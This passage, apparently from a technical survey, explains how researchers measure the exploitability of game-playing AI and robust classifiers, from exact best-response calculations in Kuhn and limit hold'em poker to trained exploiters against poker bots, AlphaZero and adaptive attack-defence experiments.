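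Experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues gained only a little over one percentage point with their own method. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) retrained mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them more effectively. One mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the usual attack to 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network.

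The usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which can point between the weak spots of the two networks and reach neither. The new attack works on one network at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's average accuracy. Restarting the old attack ten times from random positions still left accuracy at 62.95%, so a larger budget would not have exposed the problem. Under the new attack, the best mixture put all its probability on the single adversarially trained network. The apparent gain had come from a poor approximation to the attacker's best response. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) later proposed a training method for mixtures that was effective against strong attacks in its experiments, so the earlier failure does not rule out mixtures.

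### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues use a definition in which the attacker also knows the probabilities of a randomised classifier but not the result of the random draw. Exploitability rests on the same assumption. The distinction doesn't matter for a deterministic classifier, because anyone who knows the classifier can calculate its answer.

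An early randomised defence failed against an attacker who knew the probabilities of its random choices but not the choices themselves. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it. Its tests included attackers who knew the scheme but not the draw, and who prepared their images against one fixed pattern of resizing and padding or a small collection of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defence by optimising each image against the whole distribution of patterns.

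A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It starts out like the player who knows only the rules of matching pennies, but it learns from each query, and with enough queries it can come to know nearly as much as an attacker who knows the probabilities. A grey-box attacker has more access than this, but not full access. Researchers attacking the Go program KataGo, for instance, could run its network to predict its moves but did not use its gradients. The same labels are common in work on language models.

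Access to the weights makes a best response easier to find but does not change how much damage that response does. A black-box test that finds no weakness may therefore show only that the attacker had too few queries. Seeing the defender's random draw does change the damage, because the attacker can then choose a different action for each draw.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection a randomised classifier gets from hiding its random draw. Adversarial risk is an average, but some attackers need to succeed only once, a case that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues set aside. If the classifier makes a fresh draw for each attempt and an attack fools it half the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

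### Attacks and defences trained against each other

In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023, revised 2025), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues tested how much the order of moves matters in the black-box case. Their attacker sees only the label that an image classifier returns. It starts with an image from the class it wants and changes it step by step towards an image from another class, trying to keep the label unchanged. An attack succeeds if it brings the distance between the two images down to 3 within 5,000 queries. For CIFAR-10, the starting distance is about 20.

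The defence relies on the similarity between an attacker's successive queries. It compares each query with the last one it flagged as hostile, and if the two are within a certain radius of each other, it returns the second most likely label instead of the first. This gives the attacker less information than a refusal would, because a false label doesn't reveal that the defence has detected anything. Half of the queries in the tests came from ordinary users, whom the defence had to answer correctly.

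Both sides could learn by reinforcement learning. The defence adjusted its radius, and the attacker adjusted the settings of one of two existing attacks. BAGS searches at random for better images, and HSJA estimates the direction of the classifier's boundary from many similar queries. The researchers trained a learning side against a fixed opponent, except in the last two rows of this table, where both learned at once. The figures are success rates over 100 test attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier:

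| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Preset radius | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Preset radius | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (best run for the attack) | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning (best run for the defence) | 0% | 1% |

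The preset radius stopped nearly all standard attacks but very few from an attacker that could adapt to it. The trained defence held up much better, but its results also depended on who moved last. BAGS succeeded in 30% of attacks when it learned against the frozen defence, and in none when the researchers froze that attack and let the defence learn against it. A paper that reported only the second result would make the defence look perfect.

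The 30% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The attacker could not get past the trained defence by changing the settings alone, so the researchers also let it transform its images, for example by rotating them, to make successive queries look less alike. That enlarged the attacker's strategy set, and another kind of transformation might enlarge it further. The low figure for HSJA is also partly due to the attack itself, which makes many similar queries, the pattern the defence checks for.

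Adversarial training alone did little against attackers who could learn, and BAGS still succeeded every time against an adversarially trained classifier. Adding adversarial training to the trained defence cut BAGS's success rate from 30% to 9%. With the trained defence in place, accuracy on other users' images stayed within about half a percentage point of the undefended classifier's.

When both sides learned at once, the usual guarantees of convergence no longer applied, and the success rate of HSJA ranged from 1% to 23% across runs. When one side at a time trained against the other's best fixed strategy, success rates swung back and forth over successive rounds and then levelled off. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret this levelling off as a sign of equilibrium. It shows that these learners had stopped finding improvements, which is weaker evidence than calculating how much a true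 best response could still gain.

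## Computing exploitability exactly

A computer can calculate a best response to a fixed strategy in a single pass through the game tree, provided that it can visit every position. Johanson and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the program works down from the start of the game and records each position's reach probability, the chance that the cards and the system's choices let the game get there. This probability leaves out the exploiter's choices because the program has yet to find them.

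At each end point, the program multiplies the exploiter's payoff by the reach probability, then works back up the game tree. Where chance or the system moves, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the exploiter moves, the program adds up each action's value over all the positions in the information set, because the exploiter cannot tell them apart, and then keeps the action with the highest total.

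### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Suppose the system plays second in Kuhn poker. An optimal second player who holds the jack bluffs a third of the time after a check. This system bluffs half the time but otherwise plays optimally, so it folds the jack to a bet and always bets or calls with the king.

When the exploiter holds the queen, the system has the jack or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. If the exploiter bets, the system folds the jack and calls with the king, so betting is worth 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = −1/6.

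If the exploiter checks, the system checks back with half of its jacks, and the exploiter wins one chip. This adds 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/12. In all other cases the system bets, and the exploiter has to fold or call without knowing which card it faces:

| System's card | Reach probability | Value of folding | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −1/12 | 2/12 |
| King | 1/6 × 1 = 2/12 | −2/12 | −4/12 |
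| **Total** | | **−3/12** | **−2/12** |

Calling is better, so checking is worth 1/12 − 2/12 = −1/12, which is better than the −1/6 from betting. If the program had picked the better action in each row separately, it would have called against the jack and folded to the king, for a total of 0 instead of −2/12. The 0 is the value for an exploiter who can see the system's card.

The same calculation gives −4/12 when the exploiter holds the jack and 5/12 when it holds the king, where the system calls a third of bets with its queen. The three values add up to 0, which is 1/18 above the first player's game value of −1/18. The system's exploitability in this seat is therefore 1/18, the whole advantage of playing second, which it loses by bluffing too often.

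A match against an equilibrium player would not reveal this, because that player earns −1/18 against the system, exactly what it would earn against an optimal opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, reports similar results for two of the flawed opponents in its tests. Its equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker averaged exactly zero against them over the two seats.

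### Making the calculation feasible for limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in heads-up limit Texas hold'em. A computer that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to go through them all once. Bowling and colleagues later gave a lower count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷, but examining that many states at the same speed would still take more than three years. Johanson and colleagues used four techniques to cut the computation to about a day without making the answer less exact.

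The largest speedup came from removing repeated work. In the Kuhn example, the system bets half of its jacks after the exploiter checks, regardless of the exploiter's card, but the ordinary method looks up that probability once for the queen and again for the king. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different pairs of cards, so the ordinary method may repeat one lookup 1,326 times. The faster program instead walks through public states, which contain only what an observer at the table could see. It passes down a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the system might have, and brings back a list of values, one for each hand the exploiter might have. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

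The program also avoids comparing every possible hand of one player with every possible hand of the other at an end point, which would take over a million comparisons. Only the order of the hands matters at a showdown, so the program sorts them by strength and keeps running totals of the probability that the system's hand is weaker than, equal to or stronger than the exploiter's. It corrects these totals for hands that would share a card with the exploiter's. This made the end points 7.7 times faster to evaluate.

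Suits in poker are interchangeable until later cards make them matter. If the system plays equivalent hands in the same way, the program can examine one of them and multiply the result by the number of equivalent hands, which shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining tree splits into 24,570 independent parts that start when the first shared cards are dealt. Each part took about 4.5 minutes to compute, so the total was 76 days of work for one processor, or just over a day for 72.

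The researchers' result for a player who always raises matched an independent calculation. That player loses 3.70 big blinds per game to a best response, nearly five times as much as a player who always folds.

### What the measurements showed

Johanson and colleagues measured more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time in total. Poker programs of the period solved simplified versions of the game, called abstractions. Developers assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy, but earlier research on a toy poker game had found cases where it gave a much more exploitable one. Nobody knew whether this also happened in full-scale poker.

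Larger abstractions didn't appear to increase exploitability often in limit Texas hold'em. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and exploitability fell as the abstraction grew in all of them. But the gains were modest. Going from 115 million to 266 million information sets lowered the exploitability of the University of Alberta's 2008 strategies from 267 to 235 thousandths of a big blind per game. The university's 2010 program still had an exploitability of 135, although Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent could win that much without knowing the complete strategy in advance.

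Once researchers could measure exploitability in the full game, they could also try to minimise it directly. Bowling and colleagues report on two programs that used the same abstraction. Hyperborean 2011, which solved the simplified game, had an exploitability of 106. CFR-BR, which searched the abstraction for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the full game, reached 37. So about two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability came from optimising for the simplified game rather than from the coarseness of the abstraction. The improvement did not show up in matches against a nearly optimal opponent, where CFR-BR lost 9.2 ± 2.6 thousandths per game and Hyperborean lost 8.0 ± 2.4.

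### The solution of limit hold'em

The nearly optimal opponent was Cepheus, the program with which Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015, without using any abstraction. With symmetries removed, the game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than any previously solved game of hidden information.

Cepheus learned by playing against itself with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. For each action at each information set, the method keeps a running total of regret, roughly how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. In the original method, actions that do badly early on can build up large negative totals and then take many rounds to return to play. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action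 returns as soon as it proves useful. CFR+ also updates the whole game tree in every round, whereas most earlier programs sampled parts of it.

The calculation ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. It took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, or about 900 years on a single core. Compression reduced the storage needed from 262 terabytes to about 11. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, just below the lifetime-of-play threshold.

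Bowling and colleagues also used exact measurement to decide which strategy to keep. The theory behind counterfactual regret minimisation guarantees that the average of all the strategies played during the calculation approaches an equilibrium. They computed that average, but it was more exploitable than the strategy from the last round, so they discarded the average.

### Exact scores for neural networks

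Cepheus is a table of probabilities, so the best-response calculation can use it directly. For a neural network, Holeček and Lisý build such a table by running the trained network once at every information set and recording its probabilities. This table is a complete strategy, and a best response to it is exact apart from the network's rounding errors. They did this for Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board were too large.

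For phantom tic-tac-toe, they used exp-a-spiel, a software library that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. The library covers five games, including dark hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board without seeing each other's stones. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn instead of getting another try, as under the ordinary rules.

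| Game | States | Information sets | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark hex (3×3) | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt dark hex (3×3) | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

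Leduc hold'em, the usual test game, has 9,457 states and 936 information sets when suits are treated as distinct. On the same machine, with 256 gigabytes of memory, the standard OpenSpiel library ran out of memory on all five larger games.

The speed comes from a compact description of a strategy called the sequence form. It has one number for each sequence of a player's own observations and actions, which is the product of the probabilities of those actions. If x and y are the two players' lists of numbers and the matrix A holds the payoffs weighted by the chance events, the first player's expected payoff is

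u(x, y) = xᵀAy

For a fixed y, the product Ay gives the value of each of the first player's sequences. Computing it is equivalent to passing reach probabilities down the game tree and weighting the payoffs by them. Choosing the best action at each information set, from the last to the first, then completes the best response. The matrix A is too large to store, so the library generates its entries as needed.

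Rudolph and colleagues used the library to compare seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. The four methods designed for games with hidden information did not outperform three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that earned more. Many researchers had believed that these general-purpose methods do not work in such games. The results depended heavily on the settings, and the general-purpose methods did best with a much larger bonus for random play than popular software uses by default. Four of the five games are quite similar, and all the runs stopped after 10 million steps, so the ranking may not carry over to other games or longer training.

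Exact scores are still uncommon for games of this size. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports them for games more than 10,000 times larger than Leduc, but evaluates agents through matches in its largest games. *NashPG* (2025) uses exp-a-spiel for two games and trains exploiters for the larger ones. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of eight games, reports exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker and tests agents against trained opponents in the other six.

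Limit hold'em has about half a million times as many information sets as abrupt dark hex, even after removing symmetries. Running a network at each information set would take 160 days at a million evaluations a second. If the network did not treat equivalent suits identically, the symmetries would not apply, and this would take ten years.

Programs that search during play are also hard to measure, because their choices may depend on earlier searches in the same game. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes one such program, fixes the random seed, runs the search at every public state of a small game in order, and combines the results into one complete strategy. It then measures that strategy's exploitability, and repeats the process with several seeds to see how much the result varies. A program can also be too slow to measure, which is why Bowling and colleagues give no exploitability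 for PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003.

### Certificates from part of the tree

A program can sometimes bound exploitability from above without visiting the whole game. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) does this with a certificate, which consists of a pair of strategies and the part of the game tree explored so far. The method treats each unexplored branch as an end point with lower and upper limits on its payoff. It then computes a best response to each strategy, assuming that unexplored branches give the responder the highest payoff the limits allow. The sum of the two best-response payoffs is an upper bound on NashConv, however the strategies play in the unexplored part.

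Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the probability that chance and the system's moves lead to the unexplored branches is at most 0.01, whatever the exploiter does. Those branches can then change the best-response value by at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A branch also doesn't affect this value if the exploiter would do better elsewhere even if the branch gave its highest possible payoff.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm explores branches that both players would enter if they were optimistic about them, and stops when none are left. They tested it on a version of Leduc hold'em with unlimited raises, which makes the game infinite. The algorithm solved the game exactly without looking past 12 raises in a row. With 13 ranks of cards, it explored about 337,000 positions, or 9.4% of those in a version of the game capped at 12 raises. In a version of Goofspiel with a random order of prizes, it had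 to explore more than a fifth of the tree.

Small certificates do not always exist. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, two players repeat matching pennies many times, and only one of them sees the other's past choices. The player whose choices are visible has to keep randomising, so nearly every branch stays reachable, and a certificate with a tight bound must include almost the whole game tree. A neural network that gives every action some probability also keeps every branch reachable, so an exact certificate built from all reachable positions would cover the entire game.

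A certificate also depends on correct payoff limits and on players who never forget what they have seen and done. The original method also needs the probabilities of chance events. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) removed this last requirement in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, which covers programs that can only play the game from the start and observe what happens. Their method estimates the chance probabilities and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. The resulting bound holds only with high probability, and after t games it shrinks in proportion to √(log t / t). They prove that no method can do better in general, because t games are too few to distinguish two options whose average payoffs differ by less than about that amount. Making the bound ten times tighter therefore takes more than a hundred times as many games.

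Bounds from sampling can be very loose. The certificates in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* were valid in all 48 test runs, but they averaged between 0.52 and 0.94, while the true values were between 0.017 and 0.062. Tightening a certificate from 0.25 to 0.05 would have required 32,640 simulated games instead of 1,280.

Other certificates cover only a change to a strategy. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) bounds how much a player's new strategy for one part of a game can increase the largest gain any player can get by switching strategy. The bound flagged all 19 harmful changes among 162, and computing it didn't require visiting the rest of the game. But in games small enough to check, this took about 1.5 times as long as an exact calculation that reused stored results. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) limits the risk an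 agent takes when it tries to exploit an opponent. Its method still needs a full pass through the game tree, and the paper leaves games the size of full-scale poker to future work.

### Why an exact answer is worth the cost

Any opponent who beats a system gives a lower bound on its exploitability, but only a calculation that accounts for every possible response gives an upper bound. Suppose a trained exploiter faces the system that bluffs too often in Kuhn poker, and plays perfectly except that it never learns to call with the queen. It earns −1/12 per game, which is less than the game value of −1/18, so an evaluator who relied on it would find no weakness. The exact calculation finds an exploitability of 1/18 and proves that no opponent playing by the same rules can gain more than that over the game value.

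## Estimating exploitability by training an opponent

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players may bet any number of their chips. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no computer can visit them all to calculate a best response. Evaluators instead build an exploiter, have it play the system many times and count its winnings. As in a match, these winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, provided that the exploiter obeys the rules and uses only information a real opponent could have. If e is the exploiter's strategy,

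exploitability of x ≥ v − u(x, e)

where x is the system's strategy and v its game value. If the exploiter plays both seats equally often, its average winnings are the bound.

In practice, the evaluator sees only an estimate of those winnings:

measured winnings = exploitability − shortfall + sampling error

The shortfall is the difference between what a best response would win and what the exploiter's strategy wins. It is never negative, and playing more test games doesn't reduce it. Sampling error comes from chance, can be positive or negative, and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games. For the exploiter that never calls with the queen in Kuhn poker, the shortfall stays at 1/12 of a chip per hand however many hands it plays.

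A clearly positive result therefore proves that the system has a weakness of at least that size. A result of zero or less adds no information, because exploitability is never negative. Lower bounds also can't rank systems reliably, since two programs with measured values of 100 and 300 could have true values of 900 and 300.

### Local best response

Until 2016, developers of no-limit poker programs could compare them only through matches. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an exploiter that takes little compute and needs no training. It plays ordinary hands against a bot and works out each decision as it comes up.

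At the start of a hand, the method treats every pair of cards the bot might hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the bot would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The updated probabilities are exact because the evaluator has the bot's strategy and can look up how likely each action is with each pair.

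The method then looks one action ahead. It assumes that after this action both players will check and call until the end of the hand, unless the bot folds immediately. Let w be its chance of winning at the showdown, averaged over all the community cards that could still come, and let c be the cost of calling. Folding is worth 0, and

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of raising by a = f × pot + (1 − f) × [ w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a) ]

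Here f is the probability that the bot folds to the raise, and w′ is the chance of winning if it doesn't. The two chances differ because a bot that stays in tends to have better cards.

Suppose all the cards have been dealt, and the bot is equally likely to have a weak hand, which the exploiter beats, or a strong one, which it doesn't. The bot bets all of its strong hands and half of its weak ones, so a bet lowers the probability of a weak hand from ½ to ⅓. If the pot now holds 12 chips and calling costs 4, calling is worth ⅓ × 12 − ⅔ × 4 = 1⅓ chips. Suppose also that if the exploiter raises by 8, for a total of 12 chips, the bot folds all of its weak hands and half of its strong ones. The bot then folds with probability ⅔, and the exploiter loses if it doesn't. Raising is worth ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 12 = 4 chips, so the exploiter raises and profits because the bot folds too often.

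The exploiter uses the bot's probabilities but has no access to its cards, so it plays legally and its winnings are a valid lower bound on the bot's exploitability. Some bots choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet, so the evaluator has to estimate their probabilities from repeated samples. The evaluator must then draw the bot's actual move from a fresh sample. Otherwise the exploiter would have information about the random draw that no real opponent could have, and its winnings might exceed the true exploitability.

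### Results for competition bots

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. All four had solved a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. A fifth bot distinguished every hand but was limited to pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% margins between 37 and 152. In the last two rows, the exploiter had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds.

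| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition bots loses more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to its worst opponent, at 97.5% confidence. A player who folds every hand loses only 750, less than a quarter as much. The matches among the top three bots of 2016 did not reveal losses on this scale, since each was decided by fewer than 24 thousandths per hand.

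Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical. When the exploiter used only bet sizes that the two Hyperborean bots were built to handle, it still won 4,743 and 4,789 from them. These tests included no unfamiliar bets, so Lisý and Bowling attribute the losses to how the bots grouped their cards.

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but its highest measured loss was 4,020, compared with 3,302 for Act1. Both figures are only lower bounds, so they don't show that Act1 is the safer program. Their order also depends on the exploiter's settings. With 56 bet sizes in every round, the exploiter won more than three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

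### Why more options can lower the winnings

Against Hyperborean 2013, the exploiter won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could also choose from 56 bet sizes. A true best response would never win less with more options, since it could ignore them, but this exploiter can because it assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action. It therefore sees no value in delaying a big bet until it has seen more cards or the bot has put more money in the pot.

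A bot that calls every bet makes the mistake easy to measure. The best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it earns

½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response won only 34 when it could bet in every round. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and some of those hands fell behind as more cards came. It won 49 when it could not bet until the third round. This restriction removed most of the shortfall, which is why it applies to the exploiter in the last two rows of the table.

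### Three measurements of one bot

The full-card bot shows how much a result can depend on both the quality of the search and the strategy set. Local best response, limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, lost 536 thousandths per hand to this bot. Lisý and Bowling also calculated a full best response using the same bet sizes, and it won 90 thousandths per hand. The local search had therefore missed an available winning strategy and fell short of it by 626 thousandths per hand.

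The figure of 90, which on its own makes the bot look close to optimal, is exact only for opponents who stick to the two bet sizes. When the local exploiter could choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403, so a crude search over a large strategy set found almost 27 times as much as a perfect search over a small one.

The bot had no strategy for the other bet sizes, so it treated each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it knew. This can lead it to answer a large bet as if it were a smaller one. Choosing at random between neighbouring sizes helped only a little, and the exploiter still won 1,981 ± 224. The exploiter didn't need all 56 sizes, and won 1,849 with only the minimum bet, all-in and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

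### Learning what the rest of the game is worth

Local best response relies on a hand-coded guess about how the rest of a poker hand will go. The guess works reasonably well, but Go and chess have no obvious equivalent. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a deeper search and a neural network that learns how much each situation is worth to the exploiter. They call the method ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response).

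Before each move, the exploiter uses the system's strategy to calculate the exact probability of each possible hidden state, as local best response does. It then runs many simulations, each of which draws a hidden state from these probabilities and plays the game forward. The system follows its actual strategy in these simulations, while the exploiter favours actions that have had good results so far, that its network recommends or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the value of the rest of the game, and the search uses that estimate to update its record of the moves that led there.

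The search keeps these records by information set, so the exploiter can't learn a different action for each hidden card. After the simulations, the exploiter chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each action. The finished games then train the network to predict both the result and the moves the search tried most often. Earlier versions of this kind of search did not draw the hidden state from the correct probabilities, and would not have converged to a best response even with unlimited simulations.

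The exploiter can use an approximation of the system during its search, which helps when the real system is slow or returns only a move without its probabilities. A poor approximation makes the exploiter weaker, but the bound remains valid because it comes from games against the real system.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the exact exploitability. Against a player that chooses actions at random, the exploiter won at least 95% of the maximum in most games, and 90% in limit hold'em. Random players are easy to exploit, so the researchers also tested it against strategies from ten rounds of CFR+, which are better but still exploitable. In seven small games, the exploiter won 94.9% to 99.9% of what a best response would have won.

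Local best response assumes that every opponent will always call, and ISMCTS-BR also did much better than it against opponents that don't. Against a no-limit hold'em bot that calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while local best response won at most 24.4. In limit hold'em, local best response had a slight advantage against a bot that always calls.

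ISMCTS-BR recovered nearly all the available winnings in small games, but it apparently missed most of them against Slumbot, which plays a large game. It won 1,259 thousandths per hand from a reproduction of the 2016 bot. Local best response, an older, hand-tuned method, had won less than that from the original when it was free to bet in every round, but 4,020 when it had to wait until later rounds to bet. The two versions of Slumbot may differ slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

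### Go and chess

Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and searches ahead during games, to play Go. The versions differed in how they learned to evaluate positions, and one won only 23.25% of its games against the other. Yet the stronger version was more vulnerable to opponents trained with ISMCTS-BR, which won about 40% of games against it and 20% against the weaker version.

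The researchers then trained the exploiter in stages. AlphaZero plays better when it runs more simulations per move, so the exploiter first faced a version that ran only one. It kept what it had learned and moved on to opponents with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. After this curriculum, it won about 90% of its games. The earlier results of 20% and 40% therefore reflected the exploiter's training more than AlphaZero's weaknesses, and the 20-point difference between them is weak evidence about which version is more exploitable.

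The training failed in a different way in chess. In an earlier version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues report that their exploiter learned to beat a chess program that had trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not one that had trained on 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter, which started from random play, never won against the better-trained program and so got no signal about which moves to repeat. An opponent that could beat the program very probably existed, because the program could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at level 5 but not at any higher level. They suggest starting the exploiter from a network that has learned to predict the results of the program's games against itself.

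An exploiter's wins also need to be examined closely. In the earlier Go experiments, where the exploiter won with dead stones on the board, it kept playing until the board was nearly full, then both sides passed, ending the game. Until then, AlphaZero's network had predicted a certain win. The researchers' best guess is that such boards appeared only at the very start of the program's training, and that it later stopped recognizing them as losses.

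AlphaZero's search did not correct the error in time. The network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly considered it until the end, and then rated it a certain win. In one case, further search reduced that value from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the search had tried passing so often that AlphaZero still chose it. More simulations made the exploit slower to find but did not prevent it. The win rate alone would not have shown that these wins depended on the scoring rule.

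### How recent exploiters guard against a shortfall

Many recent evaluations train an exploiter with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and no search. To evaluate a policy in Liar's dice, Battleship or no-limit hold'em, *NashPG* trains a new network against it with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Each exploiter has the same architecture as the policy it attacks and trains for 10,000 updates, or about 41 million steps (64 copies of the game running for 64 steps per update). The policies themselves trained for 250,000 updates.

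Estimates from exploiters with equal training budgets can fall short of exact exploitability by different amounts. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters in Leduc hold'em against a player who always folds and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+. The exact exploitabilities were almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn how to beat the CFR+ strategy. An evaluator who stopped both runs early would have wrongly judged the CFR+ strategy to be safer.

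*NashPG* acknowledges that its exploitability estimates are lower bounds, and also compares the policies by playing them against each other. The two measures gave broadly the same ranking, which is only mildly reassuring because match results and exploitability have disagreed in other games, including a small version of Battleship.

Another precaution is to try a bigger exploiter. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit occurs in everyone's hidden hands. Their exploiters used DQN, which learns a value for each action. In the three-player game, they trained a separate exploiter per seat for a million steps, with fixed copies of Solly in the other two seats. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and 0.25 from later ones. An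 exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did not win more.

So the original network was probably large enough, but the larger exploiter used the same algorithm and may have missed the same weaknesses. The fall from 1 to 0.25 could also be partly because Solly's weaknesses had become harder to learn. The result covers only one player changing strategy at a time, as is usual for games with more than two players.

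In the two-player game, an exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3 over 1,000 hands. Elite human players won 4 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10 over 100 hands. The exploiter's result shows that it could beat Solly, but the human result is too noisy to show whether the humans could.

Using several learners reduces the risk that one algorithm's weakness decides the result. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) evaluated policies for populations of up to 10,000 agents by letting one agent deviate while the others kept to the policy. They trained the deviating agent with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, and also tried a greedy policy that looks one step ahead. They gave each learner 50,000 simulated runs and took the highest of the three payoffs as the result. PPO and the greedy policy both reached at least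 97% of REINFORCE's payoff in two environments and at least 94% in the third.

Agreement between learners cannot establish that the result is a tight lower bound, as the paper claims. The greedy policy did almost as well as the other two, which could mean that planning further ahead gains little in these environments, or that the other two never learned to plan further ahead. The researchers also checked that payoffs changed by less than 1% over the last 50 training iterations. The chess exploiter that never won would probably have passed this test too, because its results would have stayed at zero.

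### What an evaluation should report

Readers need to know whether the exploiter used the system's probabilities or only its moves, whether it ever saw information hidden from a real opponent, and which actions it could take. For example, the full-card poker bot could be reported as exploitable for 90 or for at least 2,403, depending on the bet sizes available to the exploiter. Readers also need to know exactly which system the exploiter played, because AlphaZero plays differently with one simulation per move than with 800, and a reproduction of Slumbot differs slightly from the original.

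The training budget matters most when the exploiter fails. A small budget can be enough to prove a weakness, since the robot that beat its opponent by falling over needed less than 3% as much training as its opponent. Failure on the same budget is only weak evidence that the opponent is robust. ISMCTS-BR used about 128 of Google's AI chips just to generate games, far more than most researchers can afford, and still did worse against Slumbot than a simple rule with well-chosen restrictions. An evaluation should therefore report the exploiter's starting point as well as its training time. In Go, starting from an exploiter that could already beat easier versions of the opponent raised the win rate from at most 40% to about 90%.

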